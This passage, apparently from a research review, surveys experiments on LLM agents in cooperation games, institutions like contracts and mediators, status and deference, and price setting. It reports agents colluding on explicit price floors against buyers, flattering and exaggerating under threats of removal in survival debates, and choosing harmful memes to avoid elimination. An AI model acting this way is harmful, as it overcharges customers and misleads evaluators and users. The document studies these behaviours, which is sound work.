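The gain occurred mainly within teams, so the tournament offers little evidence that rivalry makes agents cooperate more with opponents. The experiment was also small, with two teams of three and five repeats per condition for each model. A fairer test would give every agent the same goal and schedule, change only whether the teams compete, and report cooperation with teammates and opponents separately.

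Agents may favour their own group even without a contest between groups. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites experiments in which agents gave more to members of their own group even though the group labels were arbitrary. In its own experiments, eight agents in two arbitrarily labelled groups divided points over ten rounds. Agents did not move to a richer group on their own, even when moving was free, but many agents running on the weaker models did move if the richer group invited them first. In the sanctions experiment of 2006, by contrast, people gradually moved to the group that earned more. If agents stay where they are, a cooperative group can't grow by attracting members, and competition between groups has to work by copying or replacing agents.

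## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

In the simulated population of Willis and colleagues, selfish users took over large groups, and no agent could build a reputation or sign a contract. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, measures how much such mechanisms help cooperation by adding them one at a time while keeping the models and games the same.

### Four games and six models

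Two of the four games are familiar. The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point, and the pool grows by half before they share it.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller that drops to 4 while the other stays at 5 earns 6. Undercutting by 1 also earns more than matching when the other seller names 4 or 3, so selfish sellers both end up naming 2.

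In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share. An investment produces 20 points, which the players split equally if the second player shares. Otherwise the second player keeps all 20. If the first player doesn't invest and the second doesn't share, each gets 4 points. A selfish second player never shares, so a first player who expects this does not invest.

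The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without it, GPT-4o and the small open-weight Qwen3-30B. They played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

With no mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time in all four games, with or without reasoning. Reasoning therefore can't be the only cause of defection, though Li and Shirado saw models shift towards it when they switched reasoning on. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, still cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

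*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the paper's own ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round, so some recent models do cooperate without a selfish reason, at least with a partner they have already played.

### How each mechanism changes the game

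Repetition allows direct reciprocity, in which a player rewards or punishes a partner for how that partner treated it.

Reputation relies on indirect reciprocity, as in the donor game, where players get a new partner every round and see how that partner treated others. The simple version shows the partner's own last three rounds. The fuller version also shows the records of the partner's former partners, and of those players' former partners.

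A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. Its rule is public. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows a player's points in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

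Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. This is because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated for that player instead, defecting against a delegator would earn 3 points, and the dilemma would return.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose each player who defects must pay the other x points. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 − x and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out, and cooperating earns x. Cooperating is better in both cases if

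x > 1.

With a payment of 2, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design, and all of them voted for the designs they approved of. The design with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

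### What theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues proved that, under each of the four mechanisms, selfish players can reach any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They can do so in an equilibrium where nobody gains by changing plans at any stage, even after someone has deviated. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round.

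The proof for reputation requires the version with complete histories, because it relies on a rule that, as in the donor game, excuses refusing to help a player with a bad record. With simple or shortened records, Tewolde and colleagues could prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not guarantee that players will cooperate. For example, signing a contract achieves nothing if nobody else will ever sign it. The experiment therefore tests whether models find the cooperative equilibrium.

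### What the models achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain the models secured, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The figures for single games are average payoffs converted to the same scale. The last column shows the result after selection among the six models.

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | After selection |
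|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | |
| Simple reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Most of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma the two were almost equal, and in the trust game repetition did best. Trust game scores need some care, though, because total points depend only on whether the first player invests. A game in which the second player keeps all 20 points therefore counts as a full success.

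Mediation probably worked poorly in the public goods game because it needed three players to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate. If two of six models are unreliable, 44% of random pairs contain only reliable models, but only 30% of random groups of three do. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Most of the agents' designs worked. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that contributing never earned less than keeping the point. It was often enough for one agent to propose a good design, because the other agents could vote for it.

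Contracts sometimes divided the gains very unequally. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points while Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62 points, so a few very large payments could explain the loss.

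### Why selection helped

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the gain fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised the gain to almost 1. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. As GPT-4o and Qwen became rarer, the others more often met partners that also delegated.

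The result is encouraging because the models that cooperated well also earned the most. But none of the six could learn to exploit the rest, and the calculation assumes a very large population. In the collective-risk game, a small population sometimes favoured a different model.

Tewolde and colleagues could not run this calculation for reputation, because it needs a fixed payoff for each combination of models, which it reweights as the models' shares change. Under reputation, how one agent treats another depends on what both did with earlier partners. If GPT-4o became rarer, the other agents' records would change, and so would the payoffs between the remaining models. Testing selection under reputation would require running new games for each mix of models.

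### Why reputation did worse

Under the reputation mechanism, many agents defected before anyone had a record. In the first round, Claude, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. When agents met a partner who had defected in the previous round, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record did little to encourage cooperation from others.

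One defector can also spoil the records of agents who would otherwise cooperate. Suppose six agents form random pairs every round, one always defects, and the others refuse to cooperate with it. The chance that an agent has met the defector in the last three rounds is

1 − (4/5)³ = 49%.

About half of the honest agents then have a recent defection on record. The simple version doesn't show whether they had good reason to defect. If others punish them for it, those punishments add more defections to the records.

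The fuller version should solve this problem, but it scored lower in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information did more harm than good. Their own further tests make this less certain. The table shows cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma when they changed one setting at a time:

| | Standard: 3 rounds shown, 80% chance of another | 2 rounds shown | 4 rounds shown | 70% chance | 90% chance |
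|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 77% | 85% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Simple reputation | 41% | 49% | 42% | 54% | 32% |
| Fuller reputation | 36% | 54% | 41% | 47% | 41% |

Fuller reputation beat simple reputation in two of the five settings. It also did worse with three rounds than with two or four, which suggests that chance played a large part. The gap between repetition and reputation is much more reliable, because repetition led by at least 30 percentage points in every setting.

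Simple reputation worked better when another round was less likely, even though agents then have less incentive to cooperate. The way the scores were weighted may partly explain this. The first three rounds count for about 66% of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, but about 30% when it is 90%. If cooperation declines as records fill up, the score will be higher at 70% than at 90% even if the agents behave identically.

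Agents could use records when cooperating was the best response to a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without a mechanism and 4.96 with simple reputation. Agents therefore seem to have difficulty with records when they must give up points now to protect their own.

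Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation is harder to understand than the other mechanisms. A contract states the new payoffs, but each agent has to decide what a record of past events means. The agents also had no way to agree on a rule for judging one another.

Gossip may provide such a rule. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents play a donation game in which no pair ever met twice. A donor pays a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, and switches roles in the next round. After each decision, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. If γ is the value of a point next round compared with a point now, helping is worthwhile when

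γ × b ≥ c,

provided that agents help only those with a good reputation. The donor then pays c now and receives b in the next round. Universal defection is still an equilibrium here too.

Without gossip, GPT-4o mini helped in 36% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across the eight models tested, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Reports that only labelled an action good or bad could not fully replace the written judgements. Zhu and colleagues did not compare gossip with contracts or mediators, but their results suggest that *CoopEval* tested a weak form of reputation.

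Longer records can also reduce cooperation between fixed partners. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible to the models. Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two past rounds visible but only 20.6% with 80.

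The content of the record mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one full of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. A longer record keeps a single defection visible for longer, which can keep retaliation going. This could limit how well repetition works over hundreds of rounds, although *CoopEval* showed agents too few rounds for this effect to explain its results.

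The human evidence is mixed. In a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, people gave somewhat more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, the reverse of what the models did. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help passed it on to someone else, which doesn't require a reputation. In a 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which is closer to *CoopEval*, people mostly judged others by what they had done, without considering whether a refusal was justified. So people, too, may make little use of fuller records.

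### What the written reasons show

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, even when the models cooperated. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reasons, far more often than under any other mechanism. They occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition, but not under reputation.

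These results fit the idea that the models cooperated because the mechanisms made it profitable. But the evidence is limited because the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, and they may have just repeated that goal. The judging model's input also included the agent's action and points, which could have influenced its labels. The models' behaviour is better evidence. An unconditional habit of cooperating or defecting can't explain why the same models defected without a mechanism but cooperated once a contract or mediator made it profitable.

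### Signals that a partner is similar

Two copies of a model usually make the same choice, which could itself be a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that their partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, then had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both players plan to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If similarity b is the chance that the other player makes the same switch, cooperating earns 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise. Defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better when

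2b > 1, so b > 1/2.

Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because one player's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect what the other player does, so defecting still earns one point more.

Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often using causal reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at higher scores.

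Some models also responded to the payoffs much as the calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points for having a cooperative partner, the threshold fell from 1/2 to 1/5, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference.

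But the models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when they were told the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A false score could make an agent easy to exploit. For example, GPT-5.4 mini would earn 3 points against any partner that trusted a high score, and the partner would get nothing.

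Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers agreed so rarely that similarity scores based on those answers led to almost no cooperation, and the models achieved about 2% of the possible gain. When they instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they achieved 62%.

Scores based on personality or moral questions recovered about 72% of the gain. Kundu and colleagues rank them second among the mechanisms, just above mediation. However, they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with *CoopEval*'s average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition recovered 77%, mediation 83% and contracts 84%, so these similarity scores would rank fourth. The two experiments also used different models.

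Agents may be able to cooperate without being given a score. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents settle into stable cooperation when they plan ahead and infer that their partner behaves like them. The paper proposes a replacement for the Nash equilibrium in which an agent's own deliberation is evidence about similar agents.

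Similarity is less useful when agents need to make different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing the partner was the same model helped some models in games where both players should choose alike. It could hurt in games where they should choose differently, because two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice. For example, two copies that meet at a narrow bridge might both wait or both go.

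### How far the results reach

*CoopEval* supports the fairly narrow conclusion that recent models can design and use rules that make cooperation profitable in small games with known payoffs. With three repeats per combination, the study can't reliably separate mechanisms with similar scores, such as mediation and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde also stresses that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism, so a different voting procedure or reputation system could change the ranking.

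Perfect enforcement matters most for contracts. If defecting gains an agent 1 point, and the contract makes a defector pay x points but the payment goes through only with probability e, cooperating is better on average only when e × x > 1. A payment of 2 then works only if enforcement succeeds more than half the time. The designer also has to know how much a defector gains. If the gain is actually 3 points, a payment of 2 is too small even with perfect enforcement. Outside the laboratory, agents may also disagree about whether anyone broke the contract.

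Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts in a richer game. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often have to trade. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. In one version, players can only promise to pay for each other's later moves, and either can break the promise.

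Agents did poorly on boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The stronger player has little reason to help, but a contract can promise it some of the weaker player's points. Wyse and colleagues tested contracts written as code and contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn. They found that contracts could achieve better results than ordinary trading. However, enforcement was automatic, and each model played only against a copy of itself.

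The *CoopEval* and board game results show that agents do better with institutions than without them. No people played in either, so the results don't show whether agents use contracts or reputations better than people do.

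## Status, rank and deference between agents

An agent has status when others defer to its judgement, which can help a group if that agent knows the most. An agent can also care about status, meaning that it wants to finish ahead of others, and it then gains whenever a partner loses.

### Who gives way to whom

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic sociology experiment to test deference between agents. The experiment comes from expectation states theory, which Joseph Berger and other sociologists developed to explain why some members of a group soon gain more influence than others, even when all begin as equals. According to the theory, people form expectations about how useful each member's contributions will be, based partly on traits such as occupation, gender or race that may have nothing to do with the task. Members who are expected to contribute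 more get more chances to speak and a more favourable hearing, which then seems to confirm the expectations.

In 1972, Berger and colleagues had pairs of Air Force enlisted personnel judge whether rectangles contained more black or more white, which was nearly impossible to tell. Each person chose, saw the partner's choice and chose again. The two had the same rank, but the researchers led them to believe one outranked the other. People who thought their partner ranked higher gave up their first answer more often, even though rank had no bearing on the task.

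In Barkett's experiment, paired agents each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. They then learned about their partner, saw both ratings and could revise their own. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some pairs, the prompt made one agent the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee". Each condition had about 500 pairs.

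| First agent | Second agent | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-4.1 nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
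| GPT-4.1 nano, no role | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no role | 75.8% | 75.4% |

When both agents were copies of one model, the junior agent deferred 35 percentage points more often than the senior one, but only if the prompt also stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points, which could be chance. Berger's subjects deferred without being told whose judgement took precedence, but Barkett concludes that the models respond more to instructions about authority than to social signals.

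Barkett also concludes that real differences in capability matter more than assigned status. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred to GPT-4.1 nano 34 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1 nano deferred to an equal copy of itself. Giving one copy a junior role raised its deference by only 15 points. However, the first comparison changes both the deferring model and its partner. When their roles were equal, the stronger model also deferred to the weaker one 75.7% of the time, so no hierarchy formed. The agents also had little way of knowing which of them was more capable, because without roles they learned from the prompt only that they had a partner, and then saw that partner's rating.

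A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies do. An agent whose rating already matches its partner's can't move towards it, so every such trial counts as not deferring. If the two models disagreed in slightly under 80% of trials and usually moved towards each other, both would defer about 76% of the time. This would also explain why making either model junior barely increased how often it deferred. Counting only the trials in which the first ratings differed would test this.

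The effect of high status on the stronger model, GPT-4.1 nano, is harder to attribute to other causes. Its deference to GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 75.7% to 37.1% when it became senior, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's deference stayed between 74% and 78% in every role. A senior agent that revises less could ignore a correct junior agent. Barkett measured how often ratings changed but not whether they became more accurate, so GPT-4.1 nano's lower deference may have been harmless or even useful.

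These agents could not compete for the senior role, and holding it earned them no points. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond to status but does not test whether they would seek it.

### What caring about rank does to cooperation

A simple model illustrates why wanting to be ahead can undermine cooperation, though it doesn't estimate how any language model behaves. Suppose a player values an outcome at its own points minus *a* times the other player's points. At *a* = 0 the player cares only about its own points, and at *a* = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two scores. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that psychologists call the second attitude competitive.

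In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is now worth 2 − 2a a round and mutual defection 1 − a. Defecting against a cooperator is still worth 3, because the other player gets nothing. With a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

(2 − 2a) / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ × (1 − a) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 + 2a) / (2 + a).

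When agents care about rank, a contract must also impose a larger penalty on defectors to make cooperating the better choice. If a defector must give x points to the other player, cooperating is better when x > (1 + 2a) / (1 + a).

| Weight on the other's points (a) | Chance of another round needed | Contract payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | more than 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | more than 1.5 |

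At a = 1, where a player cares only about the difference between its payoff and the other player's, repetition can't sustain cooperation unless the game never ends. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave the players tied, so such a player loses nothing if the other responds with permanent defection. Defecting first also gives it a three-point lead that it keeps. A contract with a payment of 2 would still make cooperating the better move, but two such players would have no reason to sign it, since they tie either way.

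This result holds only for two players. An agent that compares itself with the average of nine rivals gives each a weight of 1/9. The threshold for cooperating with any one of them is then 11/19, or about 0.58, even if the agent cares only about its relative position. Two agents that cooperate can both pull ahead of the other eight. In the donor game, for example, only the top half of the agents survived, yet giving rose in three of the five Claude runs.

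Disliking being behind also affects cooperation differently from wanting to be ahead. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) models envy as a loss of utility when the other player has more. Envy therefore hurts a player only when it cooperates and its partner defects, because no other outcome leaves it behind. The values of mutual cooperation, mutual defection and exploiting a partner don't change, so the threshold stays at one half. An envious player can still cooperate with a partner it trusts, but it loses more if that partner defects.

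### Paying to get ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether models would give up points to stay ahead. Eight models each chose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. They could change their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after seeing a move attributed to the peer. One set of options was:

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead |
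|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B. Compared with A, B gave them one point less and the peer five points less, so the choice fits the rank model if a is between 0.2 and 1. The choice also fits a player that dislikes being behind but has no wish to be ahead. In one explanation, Claude praised B as a positive-sum outcome that gave it a modest advantage, although A gives both players more.

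The researchers' labels depend partly on such explanations. They describe Mistral Small as cooperative and Claude's choices as maximising relative advantage, but report that both reliably chose B. Qwen3 30B once switched from A to C after its peer made an aggressive move, and the researchers call this switch spite. Caring about rank can't explain the choice of C, because B gives the same lead and three more points. No value of a makes C the single best option, so the choice was either retaliation or a mistake.

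The same study gave models questionnaires adapted from research on human envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a rival's success "infuriating" when asked how far it agreed that the rival's greater intelligence was hard to bear. Yet it was the most modest of the eight models when comparing its character with that of a "sibling" model. Ramamoorthy and colleagues warn that models may invent emotions they don't have. The envious language is also already in the questions, so the answers are much weaker evidence than choices that make a model lose points.

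### Debating for survival

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, propose answers over several rounds and see one another's earlier proposals. In the survival version, the prompt made rank matter by describing a zero-sum game with one winner and threatening to remove the loser from the platform. It also told agents that completing the task was their first priority.

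The agents answered search questions with known answers and wrote research proposals and persuasive essays. Another language model scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the agent itself and attacks on others. The overcompetition score in the table is the average of these four scores. In a third version, a judge gave every agent feedback on the quality of its answer.

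| | Standard debate | Survival debate | Survival debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions, overcompetition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals, overcompetition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays, overcompetition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

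Survival pressure made the answers more boastful and less factual, especially when there was no correct answer to settle the debate. In the persuasive essays, the share of cases that drifted off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. But accuracy on the search questions fell only slightly, and research proposals drifted less often under pressure. The fair judge reduced overcompetition in all three tasks, but accuracy on the search questions fell by half.

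The prompt gave the agents the goal of winning, so the experiment does not show that they wanted to win for its own sake. Exaggeration may be a sensible way to persuade an evaluator. The same models showed little competitive behaviour in the standard debate. The prompt also combined a single winner with a threat of removal, so either could have caused the change.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the fair judge with one that favoured particular agents regardless of quality, flattery increased sharply. After the debates, they told each agent in one questionnaire that it had won and in another that it had lost. Gemini, o3 and Grok always accepted both results. Claude gave up its victory 19% of the time and almost always accepted defeat. An agent with a lasting desire for rank might have contested defeat more often, although the questionnaire answers had no consequences for the agents.

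### Leaderboards without a duel

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents chose memes to post for "karma", a score based on simulated votes. Some memes were abusive or false, and the prompt warned that moderators might remove them. Ten models, each playing alone, made harmful choices about 15 percentage points more often on average when they had to earn enough karma to stay in the game. In a further test, the elimination rule had more effect than the reward or the threatening language.

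All ten agents then played in a tournament where each could see the others' karma. Agents above the median chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and those below it 37.8%. If falling behind made agents more willing to break rules, those below the median should have chosen harmful memes clearly more often. But the comparison pools different models, so it could hide one that did react to its position. Models also made harmful choices when they had no personal stake. When three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9 percentage points more often.

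A ranking can also encourage imitation. In *CSP* (2025), a simulator of ranking competitions, agents rewrite documents to place higher in search results. Agents running on Gemma, a Google model, copied one another's documents more than Llama agents did, and their documents became similar faster. The researchers suggest that such competition may gradually lower the documents' overall quality.

### Do agents seek status without being told to?

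The best hint that some agents care about their rank comes from the game in which agents could help one another for free, where Yadav and colleagues gave them a group goal. Hiding the agents' earnings from one another raised output by 29% for o3-mini and 26% for DeepSeek-R1, and more than doubled it for GPT-4.1-mini. They suggest that comparing earnings had made some models competitive. But the same change also removed public messages and the agents' notes, so a shorter, less distracting prompt could explain the gains, especially for GPT-4.1-mini, a weak model.

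Other evidence suggests that cues and assigned goals influence whether agents cooperate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and described a non-zero-sum situation. In the competitive version of the energy game by Hansen and colleagues, agents could see one another's energy levels but rarely resorted to sabotage.

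Agents' written reasons add little evidence about whether they care how their payoffs compare with others'. In *CoopEval*, the models mostly cited the payoff they were told to maximise. Borah sorted agents' reasoning into only two motives, prosocial and individualistic, on the grounds that the agents were pursuing their own payoff and not comparing it with others', so the results could not have shown a competitive motive even if some agents had one.

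The evidence on both kinds of status is thin. Barkett's thesis used two small OpenAI models and a single exchange per pair, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of the experiment the thesis adapts. Most of the studies of rank either tell agents to compete or change several things at once.

A better test of rank would leave the agent's own points unchanged. For example, the agent could choose between 5 points each and 5 for itself with 2 for its partner, under a prompt that doesn't mention winning. Consistently choosing to leave its partner with 2 would suggest that it wants to be ahead. Replacing that option with 4 for itself and 1 for its partner would then show whether it will give up a point to be ahead. In the rank model, it does so only if a is above 0.25. Random errors could distort these results, so the analysis should estimate preferences and mistakes together,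 the approach named in the title of *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

An experimenter could separate deference to status from concern for rank by adding a public scoreboard to Barkett's task. Both agents would see each other's past accuracy and earn the same reward for an accurate joint rating. The experimenter would vary the partner's title without saying whose judgement counts, and separately vary whether the scoreboard credits the partner each time the agent adopts its rating. An agent that defers to status should defer more often to a senior partner than to an equally accurate junior one. An agent that protects its own rank should defer less often when the scoreboard credits the partner, even though refusing can reduce the reward for both.

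## Competing sellers that agree on prices

Competing sellers cooperate when they collude on prices and defect when they undercut each other, so agents can harm their customers by cooperating well.

### How undercutting works

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the textbook version of the game. Three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 to supply. They post prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price makes the sale, and sellers that tie split the profit.

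| Price all three charge | Each seller earns | One seller earns by charging 1 less | Buyer pays above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.67 | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Undercutting is profitable at every price down to 12, so sellers that set whole-number prices end up at 11. If they can undercut by a cent, they end up at 10.01. A price floor of 15 that every seller respects raises each seller's profit from almost nothing to 1.67, and the buyer pays for the whole gain.

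As in the prisoner's dilemma, repetition can make it worthwhile to keep the agreement. Suppose n sellers with cost c all charge p, and all drop to cost for good once anyone undercuts. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns (p − c) / n every round, while one that undercuts slightly earns almost p − c once. With a chance δ of another round, keeping to it is at least as good when

(p − c) / (n × (1 − δ)) ≥ p − c, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

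The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight, so agreements are harder to sustain in larger groups. It does not depend on the agreed price, so sellers that can sustain a small markup this way can also sustain a large one, as long as the buyer still buys.

Huang and colleagues let the sellers message one another over ten rounds, and counted a run as collusion if prices rose or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient persona. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

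### Price floors by the third round

Agents in a similar game agreed on prices much more readily in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents each had a wholesale cost of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agents would serve which part of the market. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

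Identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers of identical products that compete as hard as they can also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Matching prices suggest collusion only if they are well above the competitive level, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the price, the number of runs or the models. The explicit price floors are better evidence, because sellers that intend to compete have no use for them.

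Research on price collusion by language models goes back to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which measured the price level. Economists already knew that simpler programs could learn to keep prices high by trial and error, but only after long training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds without any training for the task. The agents sold slightly different products, so the more expensive seller kept some customers and the competitive price was somewhat above cost. They saw past prices and their own sales, but they could not communicate and did not know how demand worked. The prompt did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

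Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but the first also warned against undermining profitability, while the second noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. They were substantially higher with the first, and total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. They report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and in markets with random noise, unequal demand or different pricing algorithms.

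They also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices, which Payne and Alloui-Cros did not do for their tournaments. They went back to an early round, erased an agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that agents act on their plans, but worry about price wars can be only part of the explanation for high prices, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

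### Markets with different models

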